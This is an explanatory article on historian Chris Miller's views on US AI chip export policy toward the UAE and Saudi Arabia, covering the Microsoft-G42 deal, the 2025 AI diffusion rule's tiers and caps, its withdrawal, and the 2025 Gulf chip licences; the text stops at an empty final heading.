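# Chris Miller on AI chip exports to the Gulf and the AI diffusion rule

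## Chris Miller and the question of where AI chips may go

Chris Miller is a historian who writes about semiconductors and the politics of their supply. His best-known book, *Chip War* (2022), is a history of the chip industry. Since 2024 he has also commented on which countries the United States should allow to host large numbers of AI chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are the difficult cases, because they are American partners with enormous plans for AI data centres but also have long-standing ties to China. The United States began requiring licences for chip sales to both countries in 2023. In January 2025 it published the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide system of tiers and caps for chip exports. The Trump administration then dropped the rule in favour of large deals with the two Gulf states.

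Miller is a professor at the Fletcher School of Tufts University and a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chris Miller, The Fletcher School at Tufts University* (2026). His website lists a Yale doctorate in history and three earlier books on Russia and the Soviet Union. It also lists advisory work for the consultancy Greenmantle and for semiconductor start-ups, which is relevant context for his views on the chip trade.

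*Chip War* describes the world's dependence on a handful of companies that control semiconductor manufacturing, which gives them a chokehold over computing power, according to a summary by the speakers' bureau WWSG (2023). The most important is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes more than half of the world's advanced chips, as Squatrito notes in a review of the book. Miller told an interviewer for Global Finance's *The Struggle For The Future Of Computing* that only seven countries take part in producing advanced semiconductors: the Netherlands, Germany, the UK, the US, Japan, Taiwan and Korea. With so few suppliers, a government that can give orders to a few firms can decide who gets the chips. The argument since 2022 has been about how far Washington should use that power, and against whom.

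### Chips and export licences

An AI chip is a data-centre processor, such as the American company Nvidia's H100, that developers use to train and run AI models. Dent and Rumley (2024) explain in *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* that many are graphics processors, which suit the work because they carry out many calculations in parallel. People in the field call the computing power these chips supply "compute". Nvidia designs its chips but leaves the manufacturing to others, above all TSMC. The US government can still control these chips under the foreign direct product rule, which Dent and Rumley write applies to foreign-made goods that use even minuscule amounts of American components or technology.

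The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. A seller needs the government's permission, called an export licence, to ship a controlled item to a given buyer abroad. A licence requirement is looser than a ban, because officials can refuse an application, grant it, or grant it on conditions that bind the buyer. The outcome depends a great deal on what officials presume at the outset. Dent and Rumley distinguish a system in which officials presume approval from one in which they presume refusal until the buyer has put specific safeguards in place.

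The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement well beyond China. BIS sorts foreign countries into lettered and numbered groups that determine how strictly it treats them. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023), the new requirement covered every destination in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for allies and other trusted partners. The list on the legal news site Mondaq has more than forty destinations, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

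The reason was that these countries presented a heightened risk of diversion to China, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, which used the UAE as its example. Diversion means that chips move on to a forbidden country or buyer after a lawful export. BIS could therefore want a say over each shipment even if it did not think that Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would misuse the chips.

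### Why chips are harder to control than weapons

AI chips are unusual among export-controlled goods because people can use them remotely, which, unlike diversion, doesn't require shipping them across a border. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Miller in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a podcast conversation from late 2024, that whoever possesses a weapon controls it, whereas people can use an AI chip from anywhere. Most AI engineers never see the machines on which they train their systems. A company in a country under export controls can therefore rent time from a cloud provider elsewhere, or use a shell company to build a data centre abroad, without bringing any chips home.

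Heim divided the problem into three questions, each harder to answer than the last: where the chips are, who is using them, and what those users are doing with them. An inspector can count the chips in a building but can't tell from the count who is using them from abroad. A provider that has identified its customers still cannot always control or monitor the models they train. A licence that names only a buyer and a delivery address answers just the first question, unless officials attach conditions on access and use.

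Chinese firms have used this route. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the cloud as a largely unregulated channel to computing power. It cited a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had been training AI systems on around 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a data centre in Indonesia. Blackwell chips are a newer generation than the H100.

### The "cloud war" article and the Microsoft-G42 deal

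Miller had written about the politics of data centres in the summer of 2024, in an opinion article for the *Financial Times*. Its opening, which appears in OODA Loop's *The global chip war could turn into a cloud war*, compares data centres to factories and cites a Cold War precedent. The United States let the Soviet Union buy supercomputers for weather forecasting but not for simulating nuclear weapons. To enforce the distinction, it made the Soviets accept permanent foreign monitors and hand over data from the machines for American intelligence to analyse. Miller sees a similar mix of civilian and military uses in AI, since systems that optimise food delivery apps can also analyse satellite photographs and direct drone strikes. He thought it a reasonable bet that control over AI data centres would have political as well as economic consequences.

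The precedent shows that the US has sold powerful computers on conditions before, even to its main adversary, but it only partly fits the present. The Soviet arrangement dealt with Heim's hardest question, what the machine is doing, by stationing people next to the machine and having analysts review its data. A cloud data centre may serve a great many customers at once, most of them elsewhere, and a monitor in the server hall would learn little by watching the racks. The politics also differ, because China now faces a blanket ban, as Miller notes, and conditional sales are used for countries in between. He named Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kazakhstan and Malaysia among those building or planning AI data centres, and said they were rushing because they wanted guaranteed access to AI from computers on their own soil.

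American cloud companies saw this as a source of contracts, and American diplomats saw it as a way to keep Chinese technology out, according to Lider's paraphrase of Miller in *The global race in chip development could turn into a fierce cloud business race* (2024). Miller's example was a data centre in Kenya that the White House had announced in May 2024. The announcement left out Microsoft's partner in the project, the Emirati company G42, which had a history of working with Chinese firms. Miller expected the safeguards Washington demanded of Microsoft and G42 to serve as a template for data-centre projects elsewhere. He concluded that the competition that began with silicon was "now intruding into a new layer of the computing stack", as quoted in Durden's *"Chip Wars" Will Soon Be "Data Center Wars"* (2024) on the financial blog ZeroHedge.

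G42 was a hard case because of its ties to both the Emirati state and China. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had signed a deal with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in an earlier job. At G42 he signed another with BGI Genomics, which the US Defense Department later blacklisted as a Chinese military company. Dent and Rumley, who recount this history, also describe G42's turn away from China. Xiao said in December 2023 that G42 could not work with both sides, and in February 2024 its investment arm announced that it had sold all its Chinese holdings. That July it emerged that Lunate, another Emirati investment firm, would take over the holdings. Lunate also reports to Sheikh Tahnoun, so the sale was weaker evidence of a break with China than it had seemed.

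Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on the company's board. The safeguards are in an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, this is a contract between the two companies, negotiated with input from both governments (Chavez 2025, *U.S. AI Statecraft*). The parties have not published the text, but public reporting describes customer checks that exclude Chinese entities, a joint compliance committee meant to meet quarterly, and financial penalties with arbitration in London. Microsoft also considered a "vault-within-a-vault", which would use physical and software barriers to separate the chips and trained models from the rest of the site.

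Opinion in Washington was divided. Tarun Chhabra, the senior technology official on the National Security Council, said in June 2024 that G42 had been working very closely with Huawei and that the government wanted to change this. TechCentral quotes him as calling the Microsoft partnership "generally a positive development". In July two House committees demanded an intelligence review of G42's ties to China. In September the government nevertheless approved the export of advanced chips to a facility that Microsoft itself operates in the UAE, with restrictions on access and use.

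The arrangement does fairly well on Heim's question about location, because Microsoft runs the cloud inside G42's building. It relies on G42 to screen users, and Microsoft says G42 agreed to adopt customer checks that keep Chinese entities out. Much less is public about how anyone monitors what those customers do. Chavez concludes that the agreement and the export approval also appear narrow, covering only the systems Microsoft operates and not G42's projects on other technology. As of October 2025, Chavez had found no publicly disclosed agreement of the same kind behind that year's larger Gulf deals.

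Miller had rightly presented the Kenyan data centre as a move in a contest between great powers, but it ran into problems with money and electricity. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reported that talks had broken down because Microsoft and G42 wanted the Kenyan government to commit to paying for more capacity each year than it could guarantee. The plan called for about 100 megawatts at first and one gigawatt in the long run, and President William Ruto said that powering the centre would mean switching off half the country, according to Quartz (2026). A Kenyan official denied that the project was off.

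### Gatekeepers and power brokers

By the time of the ChinaTalk conversation, people in Washington were expecting new rules on chip exports. The host, Jordan Schneider, introduced Heim and Miller as guests, but Miller spent much of the hour questioning Heim, so the views in the transcript need to be attributed to the right speaker.

Miller brought up press reports that the coming rules might use American cloud providers or data-centre operators as gatekeepers for AI chips in countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia. He observed that this would in effect have private companies enforce the guidelines on use. The Microsoft-G42 contract already worked along these lines. Heim called the idea a win for both sides, since the Gulf countries would get their chips and a company such as Microsoft would supervise them. Cloud providers can verify customers and track large-scale use, and he considered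 the American ones far more reliable at this than companies in the Middle East.

Heim's own account of the problem suggests some caution here. Checking a customer's identity does not show what the customer is training, and the shell companies he mentioned exist to get past such checks. The company doing the checks also earns its money from the customers it is supposed to turn away.

Miller said there was broad agreement that nobody should build an AI cluster for nefarious purposes. The regulations seemed to him to go further, aiming for US and allied infrastructure to dominate in the long term so that these countries could set rules now and be able to enforce them later. He said some people disliked this because it made those countries "the long-term power brokers of AI infrastructure" and could limit everyone else's autonomy, but he did not say whether he shared their discomfort. Heim accepted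 the criticism as fair, though he preferred to speak of responsible AI development.

Heim added that one could ask a country that insists on owning chips why remote cloud services would not be enough. Remote access is a major weakness of export controls, but it gives the United States control when the data centre is on American soil. Many governments, however, want sovereign AI, which they host at home under their own laws. A rented service that a foreign government can shut off would not give them the guaranteed access that Miller had described in the *Financial Times*.

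The talk later turned to which parts of the AI business would keep their customers. Miller pointed to cloud computing, where three companies dominate the world outside China and parts of Southeast Asia, and attributed their staying power to economies of scale. He said countries want such businesses at home because they bring lasting influence. He then returned to the Middle East. If scale matters so much, American companies should expand abroad as soon as possible, and strict licensing slows them down. But somebody has to answer Heim's three questions for each new data centre abroad. Miller asked whether the United States should relax its controls on infrastructure or keep them strict, and called the balance delicate but important.

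Miller got no answer. Heim moved on to smartphones and Schneider to productivity, and Miller did not return to the question. He had remarked earlier that a country short of compute cannot export computing infrastructure, which would help to settle it. If China is short of compute, Gulf buyers have few other places to go and Washington can be strict. Heim agreed with the logic but warned that there was not yet solid evidence of a Chinese shortage.

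In November 2024, Dent and Rumley recommended that officials refuse licences unless the buyer meets set safeguards, and they allowed for an overall cap as well. They acknowledged that some Gulf states might see this as an infringement of their sovereignty and buy from China. Miller, by contrast, did not say in the ChinaTalk conversation how many chips the Gulf should have, what conditions should apply to sales, or which mistake he would rather make.

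## The AI diffusion rule and how Miller read it

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. It exempted many sales and made others easier, depending on the destination, the number of chips and the company that would own them.

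### Tiers and caps

Tier one was the United States and 18 allies: the United Kingdom, Ireland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten countries in continental Europe, including France, Germany and the Netherlands. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence once they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Tier three was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5, including China. The existing near-total ban on chip exports to them stayed in place.

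Tier two was everyone else, about 150 countries according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025). It grouped the UAE and Saudi Arabia with Switzerland, Israel, India and Poland. The restrictions depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it operated, so an Emirati firm could not get tier-one treatment by opening a data centre in Japan.

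BIS counted chips by their "total processing performance", a measure of raw computing speed. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, converts the limits into H100 equivalents at roughly 15,800 units per chip. A tier-two buyer could receive 26.9 million units a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100 equivalents, as long as the exporter notified BIS. The limit applied to everything one buyer received in a calendar year from all sellers, though people often describe it as an exemption for small orders. A buyer that used the full allowance every year could therefore have built up about 5,100 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027.

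Larger purchases needed a licence and were subject to the country cap. Officials would presume approval until a country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million units, about 50,000 H100 equivalents, and would refuse licences beyond that total. A government could get its cap raised by up to 100% by giving Washington suitable security assurances, but Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out that the rule had no path from tier two to tier one. Weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 and purchases under the 1,700-chip exemption did not count towards the cap.

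### Verified end users

A country could host more than 50,000 chips because those that went to validated end users did not count towards the cap, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains. This exemption mattered more to the Gulf than the cap itself, since the region's large projects involved companies that could seek validated status.

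Companies headquartered in tier one could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres throughout tier two with a single approval. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in tier one and could put no more than 7% of it in any one tier-two country. American companies also had to keep at least half of it in the United States.

An American cloud company that owned 1,000,000 H100 equivalents would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in tier one, including those in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 in tier two, with at most 70,000 in any single country. If it put 70,000 in the UAE and 70,000 in Saudi Arabia, it would have 110,000 left for the rest of tier two. The limits grow with the number of chips a company owns, which favours the largest firms. To put 100,000 in Saudi Arabia, a company would need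 more than 1.4 million worldwide.

G42 could not get universal status, because its headquarters are in the UAE. It could apply for national status, which covered one company in one country, so it would need separate approvals for data centres in the UAE and Kenya. National status came with a set limit that rose each quarter until 2027. At the CSIS conversion rate, the limit was about 40,000 H100 equivalents in early 2025, 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these limits about a year behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

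G42 therefore faced more paperwork than the American company but could have held more chips at home. With national status, it could have had 320,000 H100 equivalents in the UAE in 2027, compared with 70,000 for the cloud company in the example. Together with an ordinary country cap of 50,000, the UAE could have hosted about 440,000, nearly nine times the figure in most summaries of the rule. All of this depended on BIS approving the applicants.

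Harithas counts 19 certification and policy requirements for approval, covering areas such as staff vetting, secure transport and the disposal of old chips. Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, a strict US government standard for cloud security. Applicants for national status also had to show they were removing Chinese suppliers from their supply chains. The Carnegie Endowment noted in January 2025 that these applicants had to promise not to use the chips in ways that violated human rights, such as large-scale surveillance.

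### Model weights

BIS also placed its first controls on model weights, the numerical values that an AI model learns during training. The rule covered unpublished weights from models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. Heim estimated that the compute for such a training run would cost more than $100 million. The reasoning was that a thief who copies the weights doesn't need the chips that produced them and can immediately send the copy anywhere.

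Officials would presume refusal for tier two. A company from tier one could still store its own weights in a tier-two data centre if the site met the security conditions, so an American developer could serve Gulf customers from machines in the Gulf. BIS exempted published weights and unpublished models weaker than the best published one. It also placed no new restrictions on access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the developer's machines.

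### Miller's questions

Miller discussed the rule that month in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* with Heim, the RAND consultant Jimmy Goodrich, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis and the host, Jordan Schneider. He spent the conversation asking questions. With his first, he suggested that the rule could be read as either a major escalation that added many new sets of requirements or a natural, even inevitable, extension of controls that already divided countries into those that could buy chips, those that could not and those that needed a licence.

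Heim saw some of both. The government had now classified the whole world and begun to control model weights, which was new. But a company like Microsoft, which had needed a licence for each shipment to the UAE, could now get a single approval instead. Goodrich called the rule a natural evolution. BIS had little capacity for enforcement and did not know where all the chips were, so in his view it needed a system for finding out. BIS described the new limits on large clusters as "a logical extension" of its earlier controls. That is weak evidence for the second reading, since BIS used the same phrase for a different control under the next administration.

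The right reading depends on the country. Malaysia had been able to buy chips without a licence, so for Malaysia the rule was an escalation. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had needed licences since 2023, and the rule gave them a small licence-free allowance, a presumption of approval for larger orders and a published route to very large ones. Harithas counted them among the tier-two countries that might benefit and thought the UAE was well placed to obtain national status for its companies.

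Miller asked how a company would prove to the US government that it deserved verified status. Heim described twice-yearly counts of the chips, on-site inspections by BIS and strict protection for model weights. He also mentioned a technical check in which computers in known places send signals to a chip and time the replies to estimate where it is.

Miller also asked whether BIS would raise its thresholds as chips improved, so that older chips became freely available, or leave them fixed. Heim did not predict what BIS would do. He said that exponential improvement would push more and more chips over any fixed threshold, perhaps eventually including those in Apple computers, and that officials would have to keep reviewing it. He said the threshold could rise if AI turned out to be fairly safe, but that faster progress might be a reason to control more.

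A related problem was that BIS kept the country cap flat, promising only to review allocations for later years, while it raised the limits for national verified end users eightfold over three years. By Harithas's estimate, the allowance of 50,000 H100s would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 13,000 of the GB300s that followed. He describes this as a shrinking cap, which is slightly misleading because fewer but faster chips supply the same compute. The allowance would shrink only relative to the leading developers' clusters, which keep growing.

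Miller asked Patel whether chip companies would lose sales or sell the same number of chips to different countries. Patel expected real losses, mainly for Nvidia, because Western countries had too little data-centre space to absorb every chip that would have gone elsewhere, and Chinese customers had been adding to demand. He said companies with universal status would "benefit massively". Goodrich was less sure about the losses and suggested watching what companies told their shareholders, because firms had called earlier controls catastrophic in public and then reported little effect to investors.

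Miller asked Goodrich how much of the demand in tier-two countries was genuine and how much was diversion to China. He mentioned 20% and 80% as possible answers, not as estimates, and said it was hard to know. Goodrich said that nobody outside the companies supplying the chips and servers had the numbers. He cited reports that Nvidia had inspected data centres once to confirm that the chips were there, and that the operators then packed everything up and shipped it out. The missing numbers left a large gap in the case for the rule, since its burden on honest buyers is easier to justify if diversion is common.

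Miller came closest to taking a side near the end. Schneider had argued that the rule constrained other countries' economic futures, which was hard to reconcile with Washington's claim to be restricting only a narrow set of military technologies. Miller asked whether "the counterargument" was that API access remained broadly open. Schneider partly agreed, and said the arrangement might amount to an off switch for the future. Heim compared it to the banking system, where countries have access on demand but can be cut off. Goodrich thought a country such as Thailand would gain more from spending $5 billion on getting its economy to use AI than on building its own AI infrastructure.

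API access answers part of Schneider's charge, since a bank in Riyadh can use a leading model without owning any chips, but a Saudi company cannot train one through an API. Schneider later added that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, may owe some of its efficiency to years of running its own servers, experience that a company renting everything would not get.

Miller did not endorse or reject the rule in this conversation, and he does not appear to have done so outright elsewhere. In the CSIS paper, Harithas cites him on how Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's, not on the rule.

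### The dispute over the rule

Critics feared above all that the rule would drive countries away from American technology. Brookings called the rule "a centrally planned global computing economy" that would create an artificial scarcity of chips in 150 countries. It expected governments there to build supply chains outside American control and form closer technology ties with China, and named the UAE as one that could pay for alternatives. Harithas expected a slower shift, in which tier-two countries would use up their allowances, resent being kept a generation behind and gradually develop a modest computing industry of their own. He thought Poland and the Baltic states, which are NATO members, would be bitter about the slight.

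Heim defended the rule by arguing that it mostly preserved existing conditions. He was confident that more than 75% of AI computing power was already in tier one and more than half in the United States, and Harithas reports SemiAnalysis data on data-centre capacity that supports this. Goodrich added that the caps were generous. They would let any tier-two country build a machine the size of a new American supercomputer for modelling nuclear weapons, which had 44,000 graphics processors.

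The existing shares are good evidence against Brookings' claim that the 25% limit would dramatically shrink the market for American chips. That limit applied to computing power a cloud company owned, not to Nvidia's sales, and tier-two buyers had other ways to get chips. But the shares are industry totals, while the limits applied to each company separately. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which Harithas thought would probably take it over the 7% limit. The limits were also more likely to affect projects planned for later years than those already built. G42 and its data-centre company Khazna had planned about 400 megawatts of capacity but hoped to reach 5 gigawatts across the Middle East.

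Harithas has another objection, which does not depend on current market shares. Even if few tier-two countries would ever have competed at the frontier, he argues, telling them they were unlikely to win is different from telling them they may not try. He proposed an intermediate tier with higher caps and faster approvals for countries that had invested heavily in data centres and agreed to enforce export controls better. This seems a sensible fix, and it would have suited the Gulf states, though it would have required Washington to decide how far it trusted them.

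The two sides agreed more than they seemed to about who would gain. Brookings warned that the few companies with universal status would become a cartel, close to their regulators and protected from new competitors. Patel and Goodrich also expected the large cloud companies to find the system easiest. Heim welcomed this because he already favoured those companies as gatekeepers. His *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes compute as leverage the United States could use to shape the spread of AI worldwide. Miller had relayed a similar point a few weeks earlier as the "power brokers" objection, but Heim treats the leverage as a benefit.

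Both defenders admitted that the policy could fail. Goodrich said none of it would work if China made advanced chips in large numbers. Heim thought the most likely mistake was to assume that China would never fill the gap just because it could not in early 2025. He also said it would be wrong to pretend that the United States could have both security and open trade without trade-offs.

### Withdrawal

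Harithas thought the Trump administration would more likely than not embrace and expand the rule. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), expected enough of it to survive that companies should start preparing. But days before companies had to begin complying on May 15, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

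The formal notice took eighteen months, during which the text stayed in the regulations and exporters had to rely on the government's word that it would not enforce the rule. In August 2026, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still showed the security guidelines for universal and national verified end users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres and confirms that the diffusion rule was never enforced. It is therefore unknown whether tier-two countries would have accepted the caps or looked elsewhere. By the time BIS removed the rule, Washington had negotiated chip deals directly with the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

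## The 2025 chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, just after his administration said it would rescind the diffusion rule. The tour produced aircraft sales, defence contracts and oil investments. Trump also agreed to let the UAE and Saudi Arabia buy advanced AI chips, which Miller thought might be the most important decision of the trip.

### The scale of the deals

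The largest project was a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. It would be the biggest outside the United States, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*. G42 leads the project with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster with OpenAI as its anchor tenant, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank whose staff visited the UAE to study its plans.

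The chip numbers came from press reports. Nvidia would be able to sell the UAE 500,000 AI chips a year, and American companies would run the data centres that held 80% of them, leaving about 100,000 a year for G42. Saudi Arabia would receive at least 18,000. Miller compared these figures with the 200,000 high-end chips then in Colossus, Elon Musk's data centre in Tennessee, which Miller called world-leading. Each year the UAE could import two and a half times as many chips as Colossus held, while the first Saudi shipment would be less than a tenth of Colossus's total.

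The contrast with the diffusion rule is even greater. The country cap would have allowed about 50,000 H100 equivalents over three years, while the UAE could now expect 1.5 million chips in that time, thirty times as many. The gap in computing power is larger still, because newer chips are more powerful. According to the Washington Examiner, Nvidia's GB200 is 2.5 times as powerful as an H100, so if all the chips were GB200s, the UAE would get 75 times the cap.

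However, the cap was only part of the UAE's allowance. Including verified end users, the country could have hosted about 440,000 H100 equivalents in 2027. The deal was still more than eight times larger at the GB200 rate, but eight is a fairer measure of the change in policy than 75.

The chip and power figures are reasonably consistent. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of capacity needs roughly 500,000 chips, so the UAE would need five years of imports at the reported rate to fill the Abu Dhabi campus. Heim thought the country's capacity might exceed that of the American Stargate project, the joint venture between OpenAI and SoftBank, by the end of the decade.

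### Miller's view of the risks

In *Trump’s Middle East dealmaking could reshape the global AI race*, an opinion article from the week after the tour, Miller (2025) called the decision "a major reversal". Washington had previously seen Saudi Arabia, and especially the UAE, as AI rivals and friends of China. Miller listed three risks that people in Washington had cited as reasons to limit chip sales: Gulf rulers might use AI to violate human rights, computing capacity might end up serving China, and subsidised data centres in the Gulf might crowd out investment in American ones.

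Miller was right about the change in attitude, but the legal change was smaller than he suggested. He wrote that Trump had repealed the rule that limited chip transfers to the region, but companies never had to comply with it. The delays in shipments came from the 2023 licence requirement, which stayed in place.

Miller gave the human-rights risk the least weight. Trump had said in Riyadh that he was not there to lecture, and Miller thought the link between AI infrastructure and human rights had never been very clear. He wrote that the region's autocrats had plenty of experience locking up dissidents and repressing minorities without high-tech tools.

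This shows that Gulf rulers do not need AI for repression, but AI could still make repression cheaper or more thorough. A government that must pay people to read messages and watch cameras can follow fewer of its citizens than one that automates the work. Later in the same article, Miller himself described Xinjiang as the epicentre of China's efforts to "harness technology for repression". A better reason to doubt that limits on large data centres would protect dissidents is that a state can probably monitor its population with a tiny fraction of the chips in a 5-gigawatt campus. Conditions on how chips are used would address the problem more directly. The diffusion rule had included a promise of this kind for companies such as G42.

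Miller found the ties to China more complex and thought much depended on whether American monitoring worked. The third risk, crowding out, led to his main conclusion.

A data centre in Abu Dhabi takes the place of one in Texas only if the two compete for something scarce, possibly chips. Miller said in a February 2026 lecture that the largest American technology companies were struggling to get enough computing power (reported in Regan 2026, *Chips and Chokepoints*). If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, each chip sent to the Gulf leaves one fewer for American sites.

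Data-centre space is also scarce in the West, as Patel had told Miller, and the Gulf can add to the total supply. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, reports that Silicon Valley companies are exploring whether to meet some of their demand for compute abroad, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE hope to host it. If those companies are looking abroad because they can't build fast enough at home, as may be the case, the Gulf sites would relieve a shortage without displacing much construction at home.

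Miller concluded that the deals clearly benefited Nvidia, which would sell more chips, and American cloud companies, which would get capital, land and power in the Gulf. In exchange, Gulf money was supposed to flow into the American AI industry. MGX, an Emirati investment company, was already a big investor in OpenAI. Miller wrote that the effect of the deals would depend on whether Gulf governments invested billions in American AI infrastructure or spent the money on their own data centres and technology companies.

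His reasoning was that Washington was giving up something scarce and needed something of similar value in return. If the Gulf states pay for American data centres, total American capacity can grow even as chips go abroad. If they spend the money at home, the United States has helped build a competitor's industry with its own best technology. This is a sensible test of whether exports crowd out American capacity, but it does not cover security, because Emirati investment in American data centres would not make the chips in Abu Dhabi any safer.

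### The arguments for and against the deals

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's chief adviser on AI, defended the deals mainly as a way to compete with China for influence. Fast Company (2025) quotes him as saying that chip sales could "shift the balance of power in the region" and that the administration's AI diplomacy "boxes China out of the Middle East". In his view, countries that build their AI industries on American chips will remain customers and partners of the United States. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said of the aim, "We want American AI to spread."

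Soliman makes the case in more detail. He thinks the side with the most computing power will lead in AI, so the United States should count the capacity of its partners as well as its own. American companies could serve customers in Asia and Africa from sites in the Gulf that Washington has approved. The first sales would also establish a procedure that other countries could follow.

This works only if Washington can rely on the capacity it counts, and officials doubted that it could. Nine current and former US officials told the *New York Times* that the protections against China might be inadequate and that the world's biggest data centres might be in the Middle East by the end of the decade, according to *Is Trump trading away America's tech future?*, the newspaper's report as reprinted in the Oman Observer. An unnamed official in the administration itself also indicated that the most powerful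 AI training site in 2029 could be in the UAE, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* takes a position between these two. Only the United States can supply high-end chips at scale, so it can ask for more than purchases. For example, it could make continued access depend on limits to Gulf investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. This would improve on Miller's test, which covers only whether the money goes to the United States or stays at home, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia also have large investments in Chinese AI.

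### The November 2025 licences

The chips did not ship in the summer of 2025 because exporters still needed licences, and six months passed before the first large approvals. On November 19, the day after Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The statement did not mention human rights. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish.

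Each licence covered enough chips for one data centre of about 100 megawatts, or 2% of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year. Humain had announced hours earlier that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, more than seventeen times what its licence allowed. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) attributes the slow pace to infighting and security worries within the US government.

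At Harithas's conversion rate, 35,000 GB300s equal about 135,000 H100s in computing power. Each company had therefore received approval for nearly three times what the country cap would have allowed its whole country until the end of 2027.

But G42 could have applied for verified status under the old rule, with a limit of about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and 270,000 at the end of 2026. Its licence was for somewhat more than the first figure and half the second. Until the rules changed again in July 2026, G42 was allowed about as much computing power as it might have been under the Biden administration's system. The reversal Miller described was a real statement of intent, but it took more than a year to make much difference to what G42 could buy.

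Deliveries were slower still. By July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size, according to Just Security, while Humain had received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a programme of around 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, starting that quarter, with larger deployments planned from mid-2027. Those 27,000 chips are less than 5% of the 600,000 Humain had talked about a year earlier.

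### Where the money went

Miller cited White House figures for promised investment of $1.4 trillion from the UAE, $1.2 trillion from Qatar and $600 billion from Saudi Arabia, across many sectors. He called these "huge numbers with sparse details" but thought even a fraction of the money could be transformative. UnHerd gives the same figures for Qatar and Saudi Arabia but only $200 billion for the UAE. The sevenfold difference between the UAE totals suggests that neither is much use as a measure of spending. For AI alone, the Middle East Institute describes a promise of tens of billions of dollars of investment in the United States.

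There appears to be no public total for what the Gulf states have actually spent on American AI infrastructure since May 2025. When the licences came through, the UAE's ambassador in Washington listed American data centres, AI and energy systems among his country's investments (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). BIS later valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, but did not separate AI from aviation, metals and energy.

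American officials seem to have shared Miller's concern. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the November sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its pledges, which suggests the money had been slow to arrive. Just Security also reports investments that fit neither of Miller's alternatives. MGX increased its commitment to a Paris data centre whose main customer is the French AI company Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing firm. Gulf investors apparently want a stake in technology that neither Washington nor Beijing controls.

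A purchase by Sheikh Tahnoun, G42's chairman, has attracted more attention. According to Just Security, he paid half a billion dollars for a share of a cryptocurrency business that Trump's family had started with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. He bought the share before the November approvals. The timing doesn't prove that the purchase led to the approvals, but deals negotiated country by country are more open to that suspicion than a published rule with the same limits for everyone.

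### The UAE's new status

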